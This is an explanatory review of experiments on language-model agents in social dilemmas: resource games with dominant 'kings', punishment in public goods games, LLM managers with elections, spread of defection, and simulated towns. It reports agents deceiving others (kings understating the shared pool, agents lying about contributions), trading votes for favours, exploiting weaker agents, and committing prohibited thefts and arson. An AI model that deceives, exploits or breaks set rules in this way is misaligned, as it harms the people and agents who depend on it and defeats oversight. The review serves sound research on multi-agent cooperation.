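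| Model | Weak agents overharvesting: among equals | Weak agents overharvesting: under a king | Round in which they first did so under a king | Share of the remaining pool that the king took | Rounds the pool lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | Never | 96% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.3% | 50% | 2.0 | 40% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 63.7% | 1.8 | 38% | 3.8 |
| o3 | 8.9% | 67.8% | 1.2 | 42% | 7.2 |
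| o4-mini | 19.8% | 100% | 1.0 | 90% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.6% | 12.0 | 30% | 12.0 |

The figures are averages over five runs. A rate of 8.3% is one round in twelve, which suggests that agents among equals took extra only in the last round, when the future no longer mattered. (Borah's separate record of first overharvests lists none among equals, which conflicts with these rates.)

GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case of a king destroying the pool alone. Its peasants never overharvested, but the king caused a collapse in the first round of every run. In one run, the pool held $78 when the king compared the immediate payoffs from several possible harvests. It took $72 and noted that this left something to regrow, but the remaining $6 was below the collapse threshold. Gemma-3-27B's kings also took everything in the first round, though their peasants had not overharvested.

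With o3 and o4-mini, the peasants often overharvested before the king had done anything. Peasants choose first in each round, so in round one they can react only to what the king might do. In one run, o3's peasants reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they might as well take the full $30 each. If all three do this, only $30 remains. Even if the king takes nothing, the pool shrinks to $60 for the next round, when the peasants can empty it.

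This fear is reasonable. If either the king or the peasants keep taking all they can, the other side has no reason to hold back. But the worst case was not inevitable. Some kings preserved the pool, and o3's groups survived all twelve rounds in two of the five runs.

The GPT-5 results are the best evidence that a king's power can undermine restraint even when the king behaves no worse than a boss. In the first round, GPT-5's kings took about $26, less than the $30 its bosses took, yet its peasants took almost $16 each, compared with about $9 for its workers. Over the whole game, the overharvesting rate was 63.7% under a king, 7.8% under a boss and 8.3% among equals. Some peasants explained that taking the maximum was the only way to guarantee a payoff when the king might take everything else.

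However, the peasants probably changed less than the 63.7% suggests, because the measure becomes stricter as the pool shrinks. The first round's harvest of about $73 would have reduced the pool to $95 and each agent's sustainable share to about $12. A peasant that kept taking $15 would then count as overharvesting. In one run, a GPT-5 peasant whose sustainable share was $3 took $15 from a pool of $24, aiming for a good immediate payoff without appearing too greedy.

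The problem is clearer with Llama-3.3-70B. Its peasants took $15 each in the first round, an equal share, and the king took $60 of the $75 they left. The remaining $15 doubled to $30. The peasants then cut their harvest to $9 each, but a sustainable share was now only $3.75. Their harvest left $3 and the pool collapsed, though the king had done most of the damage in the first round.

Borah attributes collapse mainly to the dominant agent. Across the eleven models, pools lasted for less time when the boss or king took a larger share of what the others had left (a correlation of −0.86). But a king that takes almost everything ends the game at once, so the king's share and the pool's lifespan partly measure the same thing. Each model also played every role in its own groups, and a model that makes a greedy king may make fearful peasants too, so the correlation cannot separate the king's effect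 from the peasants'. Separating them would require pairing a greedy king from one model with restrained peasants from another, and the reverse.

### What misreporting adds

Letting the king lie about the pool reduced the number of surviving runs from 15 to 7. In the six models whose announcements Borah examined, kings misstated the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it. An understatement can persuade peasants to take less, which leaves more for the king. The peasants' instructions warned them that the announcement might be false.

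Among these six models, however, misreporting had no statistically significant effect on how long the pool lasted. It mainly gave kings a larger share of what remained and made payoffs less equal. Kings were already destroying most pools, so misreporting could not make survival much worse. A test with only five runs per model could also miss a moderate effect.

A lie can even help to conserve a resource. In one run, o3's king announced a pool of $80 when it held $120, then took nothing, to preserve the pool for later rounds. Gemini 3.1 Flash, which was not among the six, did worse when the king could misreport. Its peasants stopped overharvesting, but its king started to overharvest in every round, and the pool lasted only three rounds. Unequal information may therefore lead a strong agent to overharvest when it would otherwise hold back, though one model is little evidence for a general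 rule.

### Were the kings just playing a part?

A model that reads the word "king" might imitate greedy kings in its training data. To check this, Borah reran the king version on two models with neutral labels such as "Agent D" in place of the role names. GPT-4o-mini still failed in all five runs, with the strong agent taking 98.3% of what remained. GPT-4o still succeeded in all five, with the strong agent taking 30%.

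So the names do not explain the difference between these two models. But Borah chose the model with the most extreme collapse and the best performer, whose behaviour would be hard to shift. Names might matter more for a model such as GPT-5, which behaved well as a boss's worker but badly as a king's peasant.

Poor arithmetic does not explain the collapses either. Borah tested six models separately on the skills the game requires, with 50 questions in each test. All were nearly perfect at calculating how the pool would regrow. When they had to choose between taking everything at once and a sustainable strategy that would earn more over several rounds, they chose correctly at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% on choosing a sustainable harvest, yet it destroyed the pool in the first round as king. o4-mini detected every false announcement in its test, but its pools lasted an average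 of 1.2 rounds when the king could lie.

The models could solve these problems when asked directly, but often did not apply the answers in the game. The instructions may be partly responsible. The prompts that Borah published give each agent its payoff for the current month and the number of months left, but they do not tell it to maximise its total over the year. They also omit the collapse threshold, so GPT-4o-mini's king may have expected its $6 to become $12. These omissions cannot be the whole explanation, since groups of equals with similar instructions preserved the pool in 52 of 55 runs. But a king that knew the threshold and had a clear long-term goal might behave better.

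### How far do the results carry?

SovSim comes close to testing impunity, because no agent could fine, exclude or report the king. But the agents had no established norm, backed by working sanctions, for the king to break. Nobody told them to take equal shares, which Borah used only as a benchmark. Some groups of equals settled on $15 each because they worked out that this was fair and sustainable. The simulation can therefore test whether restraint survives next to a strong agent, but not whether a group that punishes its weaker members would keep punishing them.

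The agents also could not talk to each other. GovSim's results suggest that discussion might help peasants agree on a harvest or persuade the king to hold back. It might also let a king make promises it would later break. Peasants that expected the worst could not ask the king what it intended and could judge it only by its past actions.

The 55 runs per version provide fewer than 55 independent results. Borah used a setting that makes each model choose its most likely response, so repeated runs can be almost identical. All five of Gemini's runs with an ordinary king, for example, produced the same figures. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's survival rate with a king fell from 100% to 80%, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at zero. The broad pattern held for these two models, but small differences between models in the table may not mean much.

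All the agents in a group also ran on the same model, so the king was never more capable than its peasants. This remains common practice. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a GovSim study published three months after SovSim, used one model per group to prevent differences in capability from creating leaders or exploiters. This helps isolate the effect of relationships between agents, but it leaves out the more realistic case in which the strongest agent also runs on the best model.

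Developers have released stronger models since Borah's tests, but no one appears to have published a rerun with them. Better planning could prevent the collapses caused by kings that considered only one round, because even a selfish king earns more if the pool survives. But a more capable king might preserve the pool while still taking more than half of every harvest. If each peasant takes $9, a king can take $33 in every round and the pool will still recover completely. The king would then earn $26 a round, and each peasant would earn $18.

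## Do AI agents punish rule-breakers, and who restrains the punisher?

The kings in SovSim could take whatever they liked, and nobody in that simulation could punish anyone. Where agents can punish, someone still has to be willing to do it, and an agent that holds all the power to punish may exempt itself from the rule it enforces. Researchers have tested language-model agents on both points, but the first much more thoroughly.

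### Do language models choose to punish?

Language models punish readily in simple cases. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes a game where a bystander watches one player divide points with another and can pay to wipe out the first player's earnings. It concludes that models put emotion ahead of cost. In a similar game in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), every GPT-4o agent punished unless the experimenters had given the agents distinct personalities.

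Models behave differently in groups that play repeatedly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups, each with its own pot. In one group, members could spend up to 20 extra tokens to reward or punish one another after seeing what everyone had given. The other group allowed neither. Each token spent on a reward added one token to the target's earnings, and each token spent on punishment removed three.

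In this game, an agent that withheld all 20 of its tokens from a pot shared by seven would gain about 15.4 tokens, and spending only six tokens on punishment could cancel that gain.

The table compares nine models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment. Free-riding means giving 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
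|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
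| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All five gave less than any of the other four models, and four of them free-rode at least some of the time.

Models that punished more did not earn more. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini punished the most relative to its rewards and earned 37 tokens a round. Each agent would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished, and about 47.5 with o3-mini's contributions and no punishment, so punishment destroyed more than cooperation had added. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and earned 48, the most of any model.

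o1-mini usually chose the group without sanctions. In one explanation, it reasoned that nothing in that group enforced cooperation, so it would do best to give nothing. An agent that can leave for a group without sanctions has a kind of impunity, but it then shares a pot with others who may have left for the same reason. o1-mini earned slightly less than 40 tokens a round.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the rules and the wording for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and the two models still differed in the same way. But they ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each. All the runs date from early 2025, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

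The models' preference for rewards could be useful with a strong agent, which may value what the others can offer even if fines cannot hurt it. If it does not value those rewards, a group that relies on them has little to threaten it with.

### When punishment fails to raise contributions

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had language models play much the same game that Fehr and Gächter gave people. In one version, players could pay 1 token to make another player lose 3. The players ran on Qwen 2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, in six sizes ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

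In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens at every model size.

Part of the contrast comes from how contributions changed without punishment. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, so punishment had a large decline to prevent. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, ending between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens. That was still low enough for punishment to raise them, but it did not.

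The models often punished the wrong agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that gave more received more punishment. At 1.5 billion parameters, each extra token given brought 0.62 more units of punishment. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Revenge does not explain this, because agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round. Calling the sanction a fee or a deduction made no consistent difference.

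However, the targeting results changed a lot with the wording, and Teo treats them as provisional. The program also counted any answer it could not read as a decision not to punish, so the true amount of punishment may be higher.

Contributions may have failed to rise for a simpler reason. Teo's published prompts for the contribution decision do not mention punishment. They list what everyone gave in earlier rounds and what the agent earned. If agents saw nothing else, they had no warning before they chose that they could be punished, and afterwards could notice a punishment only as unexplained low earnings.

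### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents may also avoid punishing others when they choose their own rules. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), groups of six agents proposed and voted on rules in three settings, including a public goods game in which a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. In 30 runs, no group proposed a rule that members should pay to punish. An outside search program, which tried many sets of rules and kept the best, found a rule under which agents should spend a token to punish anyone who gave less than the maximum.

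In the public goods game, groups under the program's rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own. But when Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that each contribution destroyed value, the program's rules still made agents contribute, and those groups did worst.

The agents in Niranjani and colleagues' study wrote a rule that set a 5% penalty for giving too little, so the paper's conclusion that groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members seems too strong. But the penalty was far too small. If it applied to an agent's 10-token endowment, an agent that withheld everything would gain 7.5 tokens and lose only half a token to the penalty. The agents seem to have accepted the idea of a sanction without working out how large it had to be or who would impose it.

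Warnakulasuriya et al. found a similar weakness. Their eight agents, all running on Llama-3-70B, ate out in two groups of four and split each bill equally. Ordering the expensive meal was the defection. The prompts assigned each agent one of four strategies:

- cooperate and punish defectors
- cooperate and never punish
- defect until punished, then cooperate
- cooperate and punish both defectors and those who fail to punish

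After each meal, an agent compared its results with those of a randomly chosen agent and was likely to copy the other agent's strategy if the other had done better. When the researchers let the model decide how much a punishment took from its target and from the punisher, agents that defect until punished came to dominate in both runs. When the researchers fixed the ratio of these losses at 3 to 1 or 6 to 1, punishing strategies displaced those agents in all four runs.

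### Why do the results differ?

Punishment sustains cooperation only if an agent decides to punish, chooses the right target and penalises it enough, and the target then changes its behaviour. The experiments differ in which of these steps they leave to the model. The bystander games mainly test the decision to punish, since there is one obvious target and the game sets the price of punishing. Warnakulasuriya et al. told the agents whom to punish, and the punishing strategies won only once the size of the penalty was fixed too. Their experiments therefore showed that a language model can carry out a policy of punishment, but not that it would choose one.

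Teo let fairly small models choose the target and the response, and both choices seem to have gone wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used more capable models but let them reward others instead of punishing, and most of the models that cooperated well hardly punished. A designer who wants agents to enforce a norm should probably specify the violation and the penalty instead of leaving the agents to work them out.

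Punishment by peers may also be the wrong approach for some groups. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight arrangements in a market of 18 trading agents. One arrangement let agents pay to sanction each other, but the best was a neutral mediator that carried out trades on the agents' behalf.

### Giving one agent the power to punish

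Central punishment avoids some of these problems, because the group no longer has to agree on who should punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests central punishment with language models in the Hierarchical Game. This builds on the five-agent public goods game described earlier, in which each agent has 20 tokens and the pot is multiplied by 1.6. One agent is the manager and sees what each of the four workers gave, while the workers see only the total.

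Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gives a worker 3. The manager can therefore take away up to 30 tokens a round, enough to cancel the gains of two complete defectors (13.6 tokens each) but not three.

A selfish manager has a reason to enforce the rule whether or not it follows the rule itself. The manager spends about 4.5 tokens to cancel what one worker gains by breaking the rule. If that worker then gives all 20 of its tokens, the manager's share of the pot grows by 6.4 every round. The manager would gain another 13.6 a round by keeping its own tokens, and nobody can fine it for that.

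The manager is strong in this game because only it may punish. The workers' only formal check on the manager is an election. In most versions of the game, all five agents vote every five rounds, after speeches and private messages. The candidate with the most votes wins, and the manager may vote for itself.

Seyedin and colleagues ran six models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. They prompted each agent to maximise its own earnings over 20 rounds. In most experiments, all five agents ran on the same model.

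### How much did the manager add?

The most striking result concerns Grok. It contributed in only 16% of cases when it played without a manager, and in 100% when there was one. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement rescues defectors. But the agents with a manager could also talk to each other, and those in the 16% condition could not. A separate experiment let agents talk without a manager:

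| Share of decisions to give something | No talk, no manager | Same conditions, second experiment | Talk, no manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini | 96% | 55.5% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| Grok | 16% | 4.5% | 95% |
| Qwen | 0% | 0% | 62% |

Grok reached 95% with talk alone, so the manager can account for only the last five points. Qwen reached 62% with talk alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager from its own family, depending on how the manager was chosen. Conversation probably accounts for most of the apparent effect of enforcement.

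The figures are also uncertain. The first two columns describe the same conditions, yet Gemini's rate differs between them by about 40 points and DeepSeek's by 33. Seyedin and colleagues report no measure of variation, and some of their experiments had only two trials. Differences of a few points between conditions may therefore be due to chance.

Managers from another model family seemed to help more. Four Qwen workers gave something in 91% to 95% of cases when Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managed them. Seyedin and colleagues recorded no punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings they tried, even though the Qwen workers sometimes gave nothing. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the workers may have responded to what the manager said. Seyedin and colleagues report no results for a manager that could talk but not punish, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

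The cooperation rate can also overstate how much agents cooperate, because it counts any contribution above zero. Four Claude workers under a Qwen manager cooperated 100% of the time but gave only 10 of their 20 tokens. Claude agents gave 19.9 when they talked with no manager, and about the same under a Grok manager. The Qwen manager may therefore have halved what the workers gave without changing the cooperation rate. This is the closest the Hierarchical Game comes to showing a norm weaken under a strong agent, but it rests on two trials.

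Peers could sometimes keep a defector contributing without a manager. Four Claude agents did this with a single Qwen agent for all 20 rounds. When an unmanaged group contained both Qwen and Grok, however, both drifted towards giving nothing. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can restrain one defector but not two. In one exception, a group with one Qwen agent and four different cooperative models reached only 85.5%, compared with 99.5% when the other four were all Claude. The outcome seems to depend on which models are cooperating as well as on how many defectors they face.

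### Salaries, secrecy and elections

When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round, more models offered private deals. Claude's rate rose from 20 to 23.8 offers per 100 decisions, and Qwen's rose from 12 to 26. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok went from none to between 1.4 and 7.2. GPT-4o made no offers in either case.

Seyedin and colleagues describe these deals as votes traded for favours. Some clearly were. In one message, Claude promised rewards for cooperators and asked for the recipient's vote. But their examples also include a message in which Qwen offered to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent did the same, which is ordinary coordination. The salary may therefore have increased vote-trading by less than the figures suggest. The parties also honoured only 18% of the trades the researchers could trace.

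Most models lied more when punishment was secret, though every increase except Gemini's is small enough to be chance. Seyedin and colleagues counted a lie when an agent's contribution differed from its public promise by more than 5 tokens or a quarter of the promise. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never lied when everyone could see whom the manager had punished, but they lied in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of messages, respectively, when the manager punished anonymously. Gemini lied most when only the target knew about the punishment. DeepSeek never lied under any of these conditions, and Qwen lied about 21% of the time whether or not punishment was public.

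Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups running on a single model kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48, each time switching between Claude and Grok. Voters who opposed the manager split their votes among several challengers, so the manager could win with a few votes, including its own.

This result does not show that voters would keep a bad manager. Mixed groups with an elected manager contributed in 99% to 100% of cases, so they may have had no reason to want a change. They also saw only the total, so they could not directly tell whether the manager was doing its share. A better test would give voters a manager that demands contributions but gives nothing, then show them what it gave.

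### Did the managers keep the rule?

The main question about a central punisher is whether it contributes what it demands of others. Seyedin and colleagues do not report the managers' own contributions separately in the main results or the appendix.

Gemini's groups averaged 20.0 tokens when the manager's job cost 5 tokens a round. If that average includes the manager, the manager must have given almost everything too, but it may not. In the experiment that put one model in charge of another, two trials of 20 rounds produced 160 decisions by workers and 40 by managers. Qwen workers managed by GPT-4o had a reported cooperation rate of 91.2%, which matches 146 of 160 decisions but no whole number out of 200, so that experiment's rates, at least, appear to leave the manager out.

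The Hierarchical Game cannot yet show whether AI managers exempt themselves. The game records should contain the answer, since managers also contribute.

### People who exempt themselves

People given this kind of power usually exempt themselves at some point. In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) put 384 people into groups of four and randomly chose one member of each of the 96 groups to be the only punisher for all 30 rounds. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pot returned half a token to each player. A player who kept all 20 tokens therefore earned 10 more than by contributing them all.

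Punishing was free for the punisher, and nobody could punish the punisher. Some punishers could take a total of up to 30 tokens a round from the other three players, just enough to deter all three from free-riding. Other punishers could take up to 120, enough to leave all three with nothing. Players in half the groups saw what each member, including the punisher, had given, while players in the other half saw only the total.

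Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when a punisher fined someone who had given more than the punisher had. If a punisher gave 5 tokens and fined a player who gave 18, the size of the abuse would be 13 tokens. By this measure, 83.3% of punishers abused their power at least once.

| Most the punisher could take | What the others saw | Punisher's average contribution | Others' average contribution | Average abuse, in tokens |
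|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Total only | 8.3 | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| 30 | Each contribution | 9.5 | 16.6 | 5.8 |
| 120 | Total only | 7.5 | 16.0 | 8.5 |
| 120 | Each contribution | 12.3 | 16.9 | 4.0 |

Punishers gave 9.4 tokens on average, while the others gave 16.2. Many punishers gave everything, and many gave nothing. Half of the punishers' demands were strict enough that a contribution of 15 would be fined.

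The norm still held among the weaker players, whose contributions rose over the 30 rounds. They gave substantially more after the punisher had fined them. The punisher's own contributions had almost no effect on how much they gave, even when they could see those contributions. This fits the corruption game's prediction that punishers who are exempt from punishment can keep others cooperating. Every group in Hoeft and Mill's experiment had a punisher, so they could not measure how much of the cooperation depended on having one.

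The arrangement was unequal, but the weaker agents probably still gained from it. Based on average contributions, the punisher earned about 39.6 tokens a round and each of the others about 32.8, before fines. If nobody had contributed, each would have had 20. The punisher earned almost as much as it would have if everyone had contributed everything.

Letting the others see each contribution greatly reduced abuse by the most powerful punishers. The share of these punishers who contributed everything was 22% when the others saw only the total and 50% when they saw each contribution. Among less powerful punishers, visibility made no significant difference on average, and abuse grew slightly faster over time when contributions were visible. Hoeft and Mill had expected the reverse. They suggest, but did not test, that people with overwhelming power may see it as a responsibility once others are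 watching, while people with less power may worry about their position.

The players could respond to what they saw only by giving less to the pot, so visibility must have worked mainly through the punishers' own concerns, such as shame or reputation. It's unclear whether AI managers would respond the same way. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, GPT-4o agents with personalities punished selfishness 64.8% of the time when others could see their choice and 48.9% when they could not, so observation can change what a model does. But Qwen's lying in the Hierarchical Game hardly changed with the visibility of punishment.

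The workers in the Hierarchical Game saw only the total, not the manager's own contribution, as in the groups where Hoeft and Mill found the most abuse. Showing them the manager's contribution would be easy. Unlike the people in Hoeft and Mill's experiment, they could then vote out a manager that broke its own rule, though they would have to agree on a replacement.

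## How far does one agent's defection spread in a mixed population?

In Hoeft and Mill's experiment, the punishers' free-riding barely spread to the other players, probably because the punishers could still fine them. Where punishment is weaker, one agent's defection can spread in at least three ways. Agents that cooperate only when others do may stop. Agents, or the people who choose them, may copy a defector that does well. And where a rule depends on everyone expecting the others to follow it, a few agents that ignore it may change those expectations. Agents in a mixed population differ in model, training, goals or strength, and some will be much more susceptible than others.

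### Cooperators that stop giving

A conditional cooperator contributes only if enough others have contributed recently. Such behavior is one common explanation for why people's contributions to public goods decline when nobody can punish.

How far defection spreads can depend on how many other contributors a single agent requires. Suppose one agent in the five-agent game always defects and nobody can punish it. The other four contribute in the first round, but each continues only if enough other agents contributed in the previous round. The numbers they require are four, three, two and one. The strictest agent sees only three other contributors, so it stops. Each remaining cooperator then sees only two others, so the agent that requires three stops as well. The last two stop one after the other over the next two rounds, and nobody contributes after that. If the strictest agent had required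 three other contributors instead of four, all four cooperators would have kept contributing.

Language models write strategies that differ considerably in how many other agents must cooperate before they do. In the study that simulated 512 users, Willis and colleagues examined how each strategy responded in groups of four, where an agent saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, the collective strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini on average most closely matched a rule of cooperating if at least one other agent had. Those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most closely matched a rule that required all three others to have cooperated. One constant defector would therefore stop a typical collective strategy from Gemini from cooperating, but not one from the other two models.

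Welfare in groups of Claude or GPT strategies collapsed only when the share of members with a collective instruction fell to around 40% and the rest had a selfish one. Welfare in Gemini's groups did not collapse even when every member had a selfish instruction, because its selfish strategies cooperated fairly often until the last round. In the common-pool game, the strategies seemed to respond mainly to how much of the resource remained, so an agent that overharvested could change the others' behaviour even if none of them noticed the overharvesting.

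Thresholds measured in people may not apply to language-model agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that these agents, like people, respond to how many of their neighbours cooperated in the previous round. But the size of their response differed from people's, especially after an agent had itself cooperated.

A defector can also have more influence if everyone hears from it. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), one agent trained to be uncooperative cut a group's cooperation rate from 62% to 13% in a game where agents broadcast messages to the whole group. One cooperative agent raised cooperation by a similarly large amount. When agents met in pairs, cooperative agents influenced the others only once they made up a large enough share of the population. In the Hierarchical Game, by contrast, groups without a manager coped better with one defector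 than with two.

### Copying a successful defector

Copying spreads defection only if defectors do better than the agents around them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned 0.

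Twelve players then met one another in pairs. After each tournament, the program copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and replaced a randomly picked player with the copy. This continued until all twelve had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models.

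Neither study started with a single aggressive player, but we can calculate from the published payoffs how often one would take over a population of eleven cooperative players. The same calculation comes within eight percentage points of the simulated results for larger aggressive groups.

| Chance that aggressive players take over | Starting with 1 of 12 (calculated) | Starting with 4 of 12 | Starting with 8 of 12 |
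|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 14% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after criticising and revising its strategies | 5% | 23% | 59% |
| If attitude made no difference | 8% | 33% | 67% |

A lone aggressive player usually disappears because its partners retaliate. With GPT-4o's strategies, it averages about 2.1 points a round, while the cooperative players average about 2.9. Most of the newer models' aggressive strategies had the same disadvantage. Aggressive players took over in 2% to 27% of Zúñiga Bolívar's runs that started with equal numbers of players with each attitude, depending on the model and prompt.

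These results seem to conflict with the simulation of 512 users, in which selfish assistants came to dominate large groups. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the way strategies spread explains the difference. The structure of the games may matter more, since an agent can easily withhold cooperation from a defector in a pair, but doing so in a larger group hurts everyone.

Defection can spread even when the first defector does no harm. In one of the group games Willis and colleagues studied, the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. When more than half do, one member can stop without putting anyone at risk, and it earns more than the contributors. If others copy it, the group eventually falls below the threshold. By the end, only 18% of users in groups of four and 9% in groups of 64 still had a collective instruction, compared with 56% and 19%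 in the common-pool game.

### Cooperation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let agents learn from their predecessors' strategies. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the program paired them at random, and one member of each pair could give any amount to the other, who received double. Partners never met twice, so giving could benefit the donor only through reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had last given and what earlier agents in the same chain of partners had given, up to three rounds back.

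After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, donations increased substantially in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little reliable improvement.

Success seemed to depend on how much agents donated at the start. First-generation donations averaged 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful Claude runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may be bound to end in mutual defection if it starts below some threshold. If so, a single defector could be enough to push a group below it. In a group of twelve where everyone else gives 50%, one agent that gives nothing lowers the average to about 46%. But five runs are too few to establish a threshold, and the low starting donations may have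 reflected weaker strategies that would have failed anyway.

Allowing agents to pay to punish one another helped only some models. Groups of Claude agents ended richer on average, although they punished in 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended much poorer.

Selection may not explain all of the change between generations. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations could have drifted up or down even if success did not affect who survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem, in a different setting, with a comparison group that has no selection.

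### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

A convention is a rule that people follow because others do, such as which side of the road to drive on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied conventions among language-model agents that met in random pairs and each chose one of two letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last few meetings and did not know they belonged to a larger population. Even so, whole populations settled on one letter.

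The researchers then added agents that always chose the other letter, regardless of the consequences. They call these agents a committed minority, although in one case they were a majority. In most populations, one letter was harder to displace than the other, so the number of committed agents needed depended on which letter the population already used.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn the favoured letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the other letter |
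|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama-3.1 had a threshold of zero because its populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure. In an earlier experiment with people that Ashery and colleagues cite, the threshold was about 25%. Language models have no single threshold, and one determined agent can be enough to overturn a weak convention.

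Several of these populations changed long before switching would have benefited an individual agent, which requires more than half its partners to use the new letter. This may be because the agents have short memories. With five committed agents in a population of 24, an ordinary agent meets one of them in about a fifth of its encounters. But about 7% of the time, at least three of its last five partners will have been committed agents. If it follows the recent majority and switches, its next partner is more likely to see the new letter too. In a large population that followed this rule, committed agents would need to make up only about 17% of the total to convert everyone.

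A committed agent resembles a strong agent that nobody can sanction, since losing points never changes what it does. But breaking a convention brings no private gain. An agent that fails to match its partner's letter ends up 150 points worse off than if it had matched, whereas a defector in the five-agent game gains 13.6 tokens. So ordinary agents have a reason to return to a convention that most others still follow, but no such reason to return to cooperation unless defecting has consequences. Defection might therefore spread from fewer agents than these thresholds suggest.

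Committed agents do best if everyone joins them, whereas a strong defector usually does best if everyone else keeps cooperating, so it may hide its defection or punish agents that imitate it. If each agent punishes only when it expects others to, the figures are more informative about whether agents would keep enforcing a rule.

### Ten agents in a town

In the most detailed experiment with agents from different companies, *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns for 15 days each. Every town had ten agents with the same roles, rules and starting resources. The agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could propose laws, which passed if 70% of agents approved. They could also hit other agents, steal from them or set fire to buildings, though the rules prohibited all three.

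Four towns each used a single model. The fifth had three agents running on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The counts for the single-model towns come from Yetman (2026), *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 183 |
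| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within about a week | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |

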